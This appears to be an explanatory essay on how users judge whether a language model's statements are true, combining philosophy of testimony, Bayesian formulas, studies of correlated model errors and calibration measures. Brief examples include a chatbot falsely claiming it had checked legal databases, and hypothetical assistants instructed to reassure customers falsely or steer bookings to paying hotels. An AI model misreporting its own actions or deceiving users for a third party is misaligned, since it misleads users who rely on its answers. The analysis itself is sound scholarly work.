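# Alethic trust in language models: how users judge whether a model's statements are true

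## Trusting that a statement is true and trusting that a speaker is sincere

Alethic trust in a language model is the probability a user assigns to a statement being true because the model made it. Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and many people now ask chatbots factual questions they would once have asked a friend or typed into a search engine.

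A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, hurts his back and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen as well. The chatbot answers that it is not, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. He had no view before he asked, and he now has to decide roughly how likely the answer is to be true. If he puts it at nine in ten, that figure is his alethic trust in the chatbot on this question. "Alethic" comes from the Greek for truth, and "alethic trust" is a descriptive label without a settled literature of its own.

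The "because" in the definition matters. Suppose a pharmacist types in the same question to see how the chatbot does. She gives the answer a probability of 99 in 100, but she would have given the claim that probability before she typed anything, and if the chatbot had answered the other way she would have concluded that the chatbot was wrong. Her confidence in the claim shows nothing about her alethic trust in the chatbot, which may be quite low. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, makes this separation a requirement on any account of testimony, the philosophers' word for learning from what others tell us. A hearer has the evidence for a claim that she already possessed, and she has whatever support the claim gets from the fact that this particular speaker asserted it. An account that runs the two together cannot describe what happens when they clash, as when a reliable acquaintance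 reports something wildly improbable. (Probability theory has a rule for putting them back together.)

Reliance, by contrast, means acting on a statement, whatever the user believes about it. Suppose the man with the bad back gives the chatbot's warning only an even chance of being true. He will probably still not take the ibuprofen, since a sore back is a much smaller matter than a bleed. Now suppose the chatbot had told him that the combination was harmless, and he thought this 95% likely to be true. He might well ring a pharmacist before taking anything, because a 5% chance of a serious mistake is still a lot. So he may rely on the warning but not the reassurance, even though he finds the reassurance more believable. A measure of whether users follow a chatbot's advice therefore reflects the stakes as well as their belief.

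Alethic trust depends on the kind of question a model is answering, and is separate from a general liking for AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes trusting someone in general from trusting them to do a particular thing. A person may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after their daughter. Alethic trust is of the second kind. A user might think a chatbot's answer about the capital of Mongolia is 98% likely to be true and its answer about warfarin 70% likely. Someone who dislikes the AI industry could give the same figures, and a survey question on whether people "trust AI" would not reveal either figure.

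### Competence and sincerity

On the standard view, a hearer must assess whether a human informant is sincere and whether she is competent. Fricker's argument for this view shows why both are needed.

The fact that a speaker asserted something doesn't entail that it is true. Fricker uses "trustworthiness" for whatever property of the speaker would allow that inference, and she looks for the weakest property that would do so. She argues that it has to be a fact about what the speaker is like. This rules out the bare conditional "if the speaker asserts it, then it is true", which logicians count as true whenever its second half is true. Anyone who already knows that the claim is true, as the pharmacist does with the chatbot's claim, can know this conditional without having learned anything about the speaker.

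Under her final definition, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on the matter. The utterance is sincere if the speaker believes what she knowingly asserts. The speaker is competent if the claim would be true were she to assert it sincerely on this occasion. Given that she did assert it, the two conditions together guarantee that the claim is true, but neither does so alone.

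Fricker applies both conditions to a single utterance, not to a person's character. A hearer may be able to tell from tone and manner that a habitual liar means what he says this time. For estimating probabilities, though, it is more convenient to measure competence by degree over many statements, as how often the things a source takes to be true are true on a given kind of question. A doctor might be highly competent on drug interactions and no better than anyone else on share prices.

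Trust in sincerity is the expectation that a source says what it believes to be true and does not intend to mislead. The second part of this definition goes a little beyond Fricker's condition, but it is necessary because people can mislead with statements they believe. For example, a seller who has never had a customer can mislead a buyer by saying that no customer has ever complained, even though he believes the statement.

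The two conditions also differ in how a hearer can check them. On Fricker's account, a hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere as long as the hearer stays alert for signs of duplicity and notices none. The hearer may assume competence only on subjects about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On harder subjects, the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities. Fricker adds that a liar's manner often gives him away, while an honest error is much harder to spot because the speaker believes what she is saying. Her point about liars rests on common sense rather than measurement, and it concerns speakers whom the hearer can see and hear. Her point about honest error seems safe, and it creates a problem for the man with the bad back. Drug interactions are well outside the range of subjects on which he can assume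 competence, and he can't find out whether the answer is an honest mistake by examining it more closely.

### Disappointment and betrayal

Many philosophers of trust would hesitate to call a probability "trust", for a reason that goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier argued that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because those who trust rely on another person's good will toward them. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food at the local shop, people may have to go on buying there, and they may count on a poisoner's fear of the new security guards, which is not good will.

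*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later paper, notes that Baier's wording allows for a person to be let down without being betrayed, and that most of the literature since has ignored the difference. The distinction is useful here. A friend lets us down if he gives us careless medical advice, and betrays us if he lies about it in order to hurt us. A thermometer that reads two degrees high can disappoint us, but it can't let us down or betray us.

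In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner (2020) supports the wider use of the word. He calls trusting that someone's testimony is true "an accepted use of 'trust'", on a par with trusting that the ice will hold. If I arrive at work without my keys, I may trust *that* you will be there to let me in, because you always come early. I don't thereby trust *you to* be there, and if you are late I have no complaint against you. Faulkner calls this the predictive sense of trust but sets it aside, because he thinks trust is distinctive and philosophically interesting only where the other party can let us down or betray us. Even if he is right, the man on warfarin can reasonably ask whether the answer is true, and the predictive sense is the one that fits his question. Alethic trust differs from Faulkner's predictive trust in two respects: it doesn't include reliance, and it comes in degrees.

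What does the richer kind of trust add? Faulkner gives the case of a hearer who finds out that her informant made a wild guess and happened to get it right. She still feels let down, even though what she believes is true and she has come to no harm. In telling her something, he thinks, the speaker undertook to get it right, and guessing broke the undertaking. Nothing she predicted has failed. (She would be sensible to put a lower probability on the next thing he tells her, so the discovery does affect her alethic trust, but only from then on.)

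Faulkner builds on this to develop an assurance theory of why we may believe what people tell us. On this theory, a speaker who tells us something takes responsibility for our belief being true, and trusting the speaker gives us a reason to believe that is different in kind from evidence. Speakers tend to resent having their words treated purely as evidence, like a thermometer reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports an objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In her example, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger, Evelyn, overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and judges testimony as well as you do. Your friend gave an assurance only to you, but it is hard to see how that makes your belief better supported than hers.

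Defenders of the assurance theory can reply that you have a further reason of another kind, even if it adds no evidence. But the objection seems right that you and Evelyn should assign the same probability to the shop being open. The assurance affects who may complain to your friend if the shop turns out to be shut. The thermometer attitude is therefore the right one for alethic trust, even if it leaves out part of human relations.

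### True without belief, honest and wrong

It matters whether a user trusts that a statement is true or that the speaker is sincere, because a sincere speaker can be wrong and an insincere one can be right.

The best-known case of accuracy without belief is also Lackey's, and *On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel, 2014) quotes it in full. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, has believed in creationism on faith since early childhood, and she admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. She also thinks that a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence best supports. So she prepares reliable notes from reliable library sources and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils come to believe this true statement solely on her word, although she doesn't believe it herself.

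Lackey meant the case as a counterexample to the thesis that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it herself. In her view, the pupils come to know because Stella's words are reliable, whatever Stella believes. As Carter and Nickel report the dispute, Faulkner answers that Stella merely passed along what somebody further back in the chain did know. Sebastian Kletzl takes everything she says to include an unspoken "according to the textbooks". Robert Audi objects that Stella would presumably teach whatever the school required, true or false, so pupils who have only her word to go on don't know. Carter and Nickel respond with a chain in which nobody believes the claim. Three devout physicists each expect that a certain particle will not show up, because its existence would be evidence against their religion. One observes it and writes the paper, and the other two repeat the experiment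 and approve the paper for publication. None of them believes the result, and Stella then teaches it.

This disagreement is about who *knows*. None of the critics disputes that what Stella tells the class is true, and a parent who had seen her notes would be right to give her statements a high probability. So the case works for alethic trust even if it fails against the thesis Lackey was attacking. But Audi's worry applies to alethic trust too. When a speaker doesn't believe what she says, her accuracy has to come from somewhere else (here the library and the school), and it lasts only as long as that source does. If Stella moved to a school that required creationism, then on Audi's supposition she would teach creationism, and she would be sincere for the first time but wrong.

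Stella is an unusual insincere speaker because she has no wish to mislead anyone. Fricker mentions a harder case in passing, that of a would-be liar who is misinformed and so says something true without knowing it. He fails both halves of sincerity, and his statement is true only by luck. A hearer who knew the whole story would have no reason to believe the next thing he said.

The opposite case, in which a sincere speaker says something false, is easy to illustrate. A witness who saw an accident at dusk swears in good faith that the car was black, when it was dark green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example, also from Lackey, in which a usually highly reliable eye doctor tells a patient that the drops he has given her will make her vision unreliable for three hours, but for some strange reason they don't. The doctor is sincere and, across all his patients, very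 competent, but his statement is false. A patient who had been 95% confident in it would not have misjudged him, because a source with 95% accuracy still makes some false statements.

Here are the four combinations for a chatbot and the warfarin question. The examples are hypothetical and rest on the disputed assumption that a model takes some things to be true.

| | The answer is accurate | The answer is not accurate |
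|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | The model takes the combination to be dangerous and answers that it is. | The model has absorbed the opinion of amateurs that an occasional ibuprofen does no harm, and it answers accordingly. |
| **Not sincere** | The model takes the combination to be harmless, but its operator has instructed it to repeat the official leaflet, which correctly warns against it. | The model takes the combination to be dangerous, but a painkiller seller has instructed it to reassure customers, and it answers that there is no risk. |

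Alethic trust is a user's estimate of whether a statement is true, and trust in sincerity is an estimate of whether the model is giving its own view. The user sees only the answer. If the model sincerely gives a false answer, a user who correctly judges it to be sincere may still be harmed by relying on what it said. A user who mistakes a true answer for the model's own view is wrong about its sincerity but can still rely on the answer safely.

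The bottom row also obscures a third possibility, a source that has no view either way. Carter and Nickel describe a father with laryngitis who has his eight-year-old son telephone the internet provider. The boy repeats the technician's instructions without understanding them, and the father fixes the router. The boy is neither sincere nor insincere about routers. If language models turn out to have no beliefs, they are in the boy's position, and the table's rows don't apply to them, though its columns still do. The main reason to keep alethic trust separate in the case of machines is that a user can have it, and it can be well or badly placed, before anyone has settled what goes on inside the model.

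Sincerity still affects how likely a statement is to be true, but how much depends on the source's competence. If a competent source is sincere, its answer is more likely to be true, and if it means to deceive, less likely. If a source is incompetent, its sincerity is very weak evidence that its answer is true. A hearer who concludes that a source is right because it means well has not considered whether it is competent.

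### Competence and alignment in AI assistants

The closest parallel to this division in the literature on AI comes from Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they write about trust in developers as employees of one. They ask when users' trust in an assistant is justified, and divide that trust into trust in competence and trust in alignment. Users trust an assistant's competence when they believe it can do what they expect of it, and they trust its alignment when they believe it fits their values and interests. Users can also place both kinds of trust in the developer, which needs competence to build a capable assistant, and needs the motives and commitments as well as the skill to build an aligned one.

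Competence and alignment partly match Fricker's competence and sincerity, but both are broader, alignment considerably so. For Manzini and colleagues, alignment covers both integrity, meaning keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence, meaning having intentions in line with the truster's own. Trust in sincerity is one part of trust in alignment and falls mostly under integrity. One of their examples is a user who thinks his assistant books holidays according to his preferences, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to him. Every statement this assistant makes about a hotel could be true and sincere, and the user's trust in its alignment would still be misplaced. Their competence is broader than Fricker's because it includes tasks like planning a party and paying for the venue, where there may be no statement to believe.

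The two schemes classify one failure differently. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss medical problems. It gives advice that sounds compelling but is unsafe. They count this as a failure of alignment, because the assistant doesn't behave as its developers intended. By Fricker's division it is a failure of competence, similar to a person's honest mistake, and belongs in the top right cell of the table. So if a study finds that users trust an assistant's "alignment" too much, they may be overrating how often it is right rather than how honest it is.

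Alethic trust is an estimate of whether a statement is true. An assistant's statement can be false because the assistant lacks the knowledge or because its goals or instructions keep that knowledge out of the answer, so alethic trust is not the same as trust in the assistant's knowledge or trust in its sincerity.

They follow Baier closely on betrayal. They put the word in quotation marks when they apply it to an assistant, and they hold that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone because it lacks the psychological states that betrayal requires, though its developers have them. If a bad answer about warfarin harms a user, he may have grounds only to be disappointed with the model, but he may have grounds to feel betrayed by a company that knew of the fault and kept quiet.

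Manzini and colleagues also adopt from the philosophical literature the idea that people need less trust when they have more evidence. This doesn't hold for alethic trust. If someone checked a thousand of the chatbot's answers on drug interactions and published the results, the man with the bad back would have more evidence for his estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. The estimate might rise or fall, but he would need one just as much. What Manzini and colleagues call *confidence* is arguably closer to alethic trust than what they call trust. It is the assured reliance that patients place in a hospital doctor they have never met, and whose motives they don't know, because they believe in the system of certificates and professional rules she works under.

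## How much a model's statement should raise the probability of a claim

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining what a user already thought of a claim with the support that a chatbot's answer gives it. It needs three numbers. Let b be the probability the user gave the claim before asking (the prior), h the chance that the model affirms the claim if it is true, and f the chance that the model affirms it if it is false. Then the probability that the claim is true, given that the model said so, is

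P(true | said) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Counting claims shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a model affirms 90% of true claims (h = 0.9) and 20% of false ones (f = 0.2), and a user asks it about 1,000 claims, half of them true. The model affirms 450 of the 500 true claims and 100 of the 500 false ones, so 450 of the 550 claims it affirms, or 82%, are true. Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 claims are true. The model affirms 90 of those and 180 of the 900 false ones, so only 90 of the 270 claims it affirms, or 33%, are true. The percentage falls because more of the claims are false, even though h and f haven't changed.

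The model's statement multiplies the prior odds by h/f, here 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. The man on warfarin, who went from no view to a probability of 0.9, was treating the chatbot's warning as nine times as likely if the combination was dangerous than if it was safe. The pharmacist started at 0.99. With a ratio of 4.5, the chatbot's agreement raises her probability to 0.998, and a denial would have lowered it only to about 0.93.

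Even when h is high, a model's statement is weak evidence unless f is low. For example, if a chatbot warns against every dangerous combination of drugs (h = 1) and 80% of the harmless ones (f = 0.8), its warning should raise a user's probability that a combination is dangerous from 0.5 to only 0.56. If the chatbot instead said the combination was safe, the user could be certain that it was, because the chatbot never says this about a dangerous one.

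A low prior matters much less when a claim is improbable only because it is specific. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a fair lottery. Any particular ticket was very unlikely to win, but a witness loses no credibility by naming the winner, because f is tiny too: a mistaken witness could have named any of the other tickets. The same applies to a chatbot asked for the year of a battle, if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong years. With 100 possible years, a model that is right 90% of the time then raises the probability of the year it names from 0.01 to 0.9. But if the model answers 1415 whenever it is wrong, f for that year is 0.1, and a user told "1415" should give it a probability of only about 0.08.

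### When the user does not know how reliable the source is

Users rarely know h and f. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a hearer in this position. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes and tests it. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable source affirms claims with probability a, whether or not they are true. If the hearer gives probability r to the source being reliable, then h = r + (1 − r)a and f = (1 − r)a. The values h = 0.9 and f = 0.2 fit a source that is 70% likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, affirms two claims in three.

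In this model, the hearer also updates their estimate of how likely the source is to be reliable. When the source affirms a claim, that estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.76 if the hearer gave the claim a prior of 0.9, but falls to 0.26 if the prior was 0.1. A hearer who is badly wrong about the subject will therefore trust a reliable source less after it tells the truth.

In an alternative model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, the hearer spreads belief over a range of possible reliabilities, including the possibility that the source is wrong more often than right. Collins and colleagues give the example of such a source: a used-car dealer whose praise of one vehicle is a reason to prefer the other. In their experiments, people read, for example, a claim by either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants gave more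 weight to claims from more reliable sources, and they also revised their view of the source according to how expected the claim was. Two earlier studies in *Argument Content and Argument Source* found that an argument's content and its source's reliability combine by multiplication, as Bayes' theorem requires. So people follow the rule at least roughly, though these studies used sources in short written scenarios, not chatbots.

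### Splitting the result by sincerity

The same probability can be divided according to whether the source is sincere. Let s be the probability that the statement is sincere, c the accuracy of the source's sincere statements, and d the accuracy of its other statements. Then

P(true | said) = sc + (1 − s)d

The formula averages the accuracy of sincere and insincere statements, weighted by how likely the statement is to be of each kind. Unlike h, c and d are the shares of the source's statements that are true, so they already reflect how many of the claims in question were true to begin with. They will change if the source moves to a different kind of question.

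| Source | s | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but ill-informed | 1 | 0.6 | does not matter | 0.60 |
| Mostly sincere and well-informed | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.865 |
| Insincere but accurate | 0 | does not matter | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The least sincere source in the table deserves the most belief. Lackey's creationist teacher is such a source when she uses good notes to teach evolution, which she doesn't believe in.

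More sincerity raises the result only if c is greater than d. Making a source completely sincere changes the result by (1 − s)(c − d), which is the largest possible gain from sincerity when c exceeds d. For the mostly sincere source, the gain is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, which would bring the result to 0.95. The ill-informed source is already fully sincere, so its result would not change. If the insincere but accurate source would be right only 60% of the time when giving its own view, making it sincere would lower the result by 0.35.

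This calculation holds c and d fixed. In practice, whatever convinces a user that a source is honest may also be evidence about its competence, in which case c changes too, but that inference needs its own support. The formula still applies if models have no beliefs. In that case, none of their statements are sincere, so s is 0 and d is the model's accuracy.

### Asking the same model twice

If two answers were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. One affirmation with a ratio of 4.5 would raise a user's probability for the claim from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second would raise it to 0.95. If the second answer were certain to repeat the first, it would add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.82. Answers from the same model are usually much closer to this second case.

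A chatbot may repeat a mistake in a fresh conversation, even though it picks its words partly at random and the two conversations do not affect each other. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) explains that separate samples for a fixed prompt are independent, but they become correlated when someone pools them across many prompts to judge the model. A user with one question faces a version of the same problem, because he doesn't know whether the model tends to get that question right or has picked up a common mistake about it. If it has picked up a mistake, the next sample will probably repeat it.

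Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much a model's repeated answers share the same errors. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. With a correlation of ρ, N answers are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so two answers were worth about 1.05 and 30 were worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had not shared a bias on each question. These were fairly small models making numerical estimates, so the exact figures may not apply to a large chatbot answering a medical question.

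Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a related problem in a larger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants in a graduate computer science course had the model answer each question 50 times, using questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. A smaller version of the model gave consistent answers less often, but its majority answer was wrong in only 36% of high-agreement cases. Agreement was associated with correctness in every comparison Ding made, so it is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The questions were chosen to be hard, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. In a small exploratory check on the more recent Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

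Disagreement between a model's answers is more useful than agreement. If a chatbot calls a combination of drugs dangerous in one conversation and safe in another, a user who knows no pharmacology can tell that one of the answers is false.

Asking a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance, and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. A second model is still better than a second answer from the first. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

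### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a user's probabilities are. The probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the statements prove true, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 are true. They discriminate well if the user gives true statements higher probabilities than false ones.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
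|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by the probability the user gave them, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of answers that were true, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

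ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share true − average probability|

Four of the five answers Ana put at 0.9 were true (0.8), as were two of the five she put at 0.3 (0.4). Her probability was off by 0.1 in both groups, so her expected calibration error is 0.1. Ben's is zero because he said 0.6 every time and six of the ten answers were true.

But Ben's figures don't help in deciding which answers to check. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count as half a win. Ana scores 0.71 and Ben scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. Ben's combination of perfect calibration and no discrimination is the degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation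 in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so Ana's would stay at 0.71 if she added 0.1 to every probability, even though she would then assign a probability of 1 to a false answer. The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, so Ana's 0.21 beats Ben's 0.24.

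The expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. If we put all ten of Ana's answers in a single bin, her average probability of 0.6 equals the share of answers that were true, so her error is zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a low error is also easy to get when nearly everything is true. If a chatbot is right 97 times in 100, a user who gives every answer a probability of 0.99 has an error of only 0.02, even though she can't tell which three answers are wrong.

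### Whether there is a rate to estimate

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts the assumption behind all of this, that a chatbot has an accuracy for users to estimate. He argues that reporting a percentage of true outputs for chatbots would make no sense, because a figure for ChatGPT would imply nothing about Gemini. Companies also keep altering their models, sometimes only to remove one embarrassing answer, and the accuracy of a single chatbot varies with the topic and the exact wording of the prompt.

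So Magnus looks instead at how people ordinarily decide whether to believe what they read online, and finds that most of these methods fail for chatbots. He begins with authority. People believe some sources because they are established and reputable, but he argues that a chatbot only has a model of discourse, not of the world that discourse is about. In his view it can't care about truth, so its output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He mentions that a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it couldn't do.

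Magnus considers a counterexample, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello that appears to represent the state of the board internally. He replies that this model was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot's training data mixes games with chatter about them and with Shakespeare's play. That mixture is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't tell us how many. A model's indifference to truth doesn't tell us either. It shows at most that s is 0, and d could still have any value. People are right to believe a good thermometer, even though it is also indifferent to truth.

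His case against treating a plausible style as evidence is stronger. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so an expert style is evidence of expertise in people. Language models learn to reproduce the style whether or not the content is right. If a model's false statements are as fluent as its true ones, fluency has a ratio of 1 in the formula and should not change how probable the reader thinks a claim is.

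Plausibility of content is a better guide, but on Magnus's view it only helps readers reject claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in philosophy of science, and the answer was that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that without knowing the subject, because Popper and Lewis don't appear in the thesis's name. She might reasonably discount the rest of the answer too, as Bovens and Hartmann's model implies. Magnus says that a person's sincere assertion of something plausible may be enough reason to believe it, but that a chatbot's answer doesn't show when it is only a guess. This seems right about what the chatbot's answer adds, though the reader can still believe a plausible claim as much as she did before asking.

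Magnus's next method is to check a source on the parts of a topic one already knows and then trust it on the rest. He calls this "calibration", though it differs from the calibration measured above. With a human expert, it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. ChatGPT, however, gave a good account of the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea related to the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and then got the thesis itself wrong. When asked about the thesis without that earlier discussion, it said it had no information. The earlier, correct part of the conversation had primed it to make something up. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) offers some support for the worry about context. Independently drawn answers from one model showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together, but this tendency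 did appear when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

The remaining method is sampling, which means believing only what several sources report. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and the work on correlated errors largely supports him. A reader could also consult traditional sources, but Magnus asks why such a reader would need the chatbot at all. One reason is that a chatbot may find in seconds a claim that would otherwise take an hour to find but only takes a minute to check.

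The examples are old, since Magnus submitted the paper in November 2023 and the exchanges about the thesis were with ChatGPT 3.5. He also admits that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots cannot be trusted, since there may be other methods. One obvious method, which he set aside at the start, is to measure how often a particular model is right on a particular kind of question.

He is right that no single figure describes a model's accuracy. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the science questions and 17% of a set of competition mathematics problems. But people's accuracy also varies by subject, and a doctor can still have a particular accuracy on drug interactions. For a model's accuracy rate to be useful, it only needs to be reasonably steady within a class of questions.

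There is some evidence that an accuracy rate measured with one form of question can hold for another. The participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of the model they used. When Ding re-ran 48 of the science questions with one fixed prompt and a recorded version, GPT-4.1 again got 48% right. However, shuffling the order of the answer options lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 29% on a set of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The samples are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, but it would be unwise to assume that a rate holds for every form of question.

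*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives rates for a much narrower subject. The best of its 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A Colombian lawyer who asks the same version of the best model a question like those in the test could reasonably start from a probability of about 0.9 that its answer is correct. She would then have a reason for trust that she can explain clearly, as Magnus asks.

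The man on warfarin is in a worse position than the lawyer. His question is about drug interactions, but it is also a yes-or-no question, a safety question, and one from a layman who may have left out something important. The model's accuracy might differ across these classes, and he probably doesn't know the rate for any of them. The lawyer has a figure, but if she gives 0.9 to every answer, she will be about as well calibrated as Ben and will discriminate no better than he does. To do better, she needs some sign that distinguishes the model's true answers from its false ones.

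## Whether a language model can be sincere, and whether trust requires it

A sincere speaker says what she believes. If a language model has no beliefs, it can't be sincere, and it can't lie either. Philosophers disagree about whether current models have anything like beliefs and about what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They can also ask whether a user needs a model to be sincere in order to trust its answers.

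In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) holds that nobody should trust a chatbot in the way they trust a person. Like Baier, he thinks that trusting a person takes more than relying on them. He leaves open what more it takes in general, but for informants he requires only that they present what they believe. A liar who muddles his facts and so tells the truth by accident doesn't do this, and anyone who found him out would feel betrayed. Lackey's creationist teacher doesn't do it either, so Pritchard counts her as untrustworthy, even though he thinks her pupils should rely on her lessons.

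In his view, a chatbot could never meet this condition. Its developers trained it on vast amounts of human writing, and it learned to mimic the results of human thought without thinking. It doesn't understand its own sentences, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve them, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. Users who treat it as a person are making a mistake that computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that people talked to as if it understood them.

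Pritchard's condition is modest, and on many accounts trust requires more. A car salesman who keeps quiet while a buyer misjudges a car has said nothing he disbelieves, but the buyer will still feel betrayed. The weak point in Pritchard's argument is the claim that models understand nothing. He mostly cites other authors for it and mentions that some researchers disagree. Calling a model a mimic doesn't show that it understands nothing, because a model could mimic a chemist's answers by representing some chemistry.

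### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a related charge in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), one Magnus also makes, that chatbots produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They dislike the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests a lapse in a system that normally perceives the facts. They argue that a chatbot produces true and false statements in the same way, by generating text that looks as if a person wrote it. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and they think ChatGPT produces it only if it makes sense to credit it with intentions.

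Pritchard agrees that chatbots are indifferent to the truth, and his evidence is that a chatbot usually concedes at once when a user points out that it has given false information. He argues that a liar would stick to the story, and that the quick concession also shows the chatbot wasn't confused. But a person who misremembers the title of a book also concedes when corrected, and we don't conclude that she never cared whether it was right.

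Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that even calling a language model a "bullshitter" may be too generous. A human bullshitter knows that truth ought to govern what people assert, but ignores this norm. Almotahari doubts that present models have this knowledge.

People who make these charges often point out that developers train models to predict the next piece of text, which a model can do well without any check on whether the text is true. But developers also train models further. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that this further training can change the text's function. Training on prediction alone may give a model's sentences only the function of being statistically likely, but if developers then fine-tune the model in the right way, its sentences may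 acquire the function of being true or informative. This answers the complaint that a chatbot's accuracy is a mere side effect, but it doesn't show that the chatbot believes anything, since a thermometer's readings also have the function of being correct and a thermometer has no beliefs.

Experiments on models' internal activity come closer to showing that models have beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe work by Marks and Tegmark (2024) on two models from the LLaMA family. Marks and Tegmark found features of the models' internal activity that tracked whether the statement being processed was true. When they altered those features directly, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states that are at least somewhat like beliefs, and that these states help cause what the models say.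 They add that researchers who urged caution about earlier experiments of this kind still regard the question as open.

If Williams and Bayne are right, the claim that models produce text with no regard for truth is too strong. Tampering with a model's record of what is true changes its output, so the record must have had some influence. It may have none in other cases, such as when the model makes up a reference.

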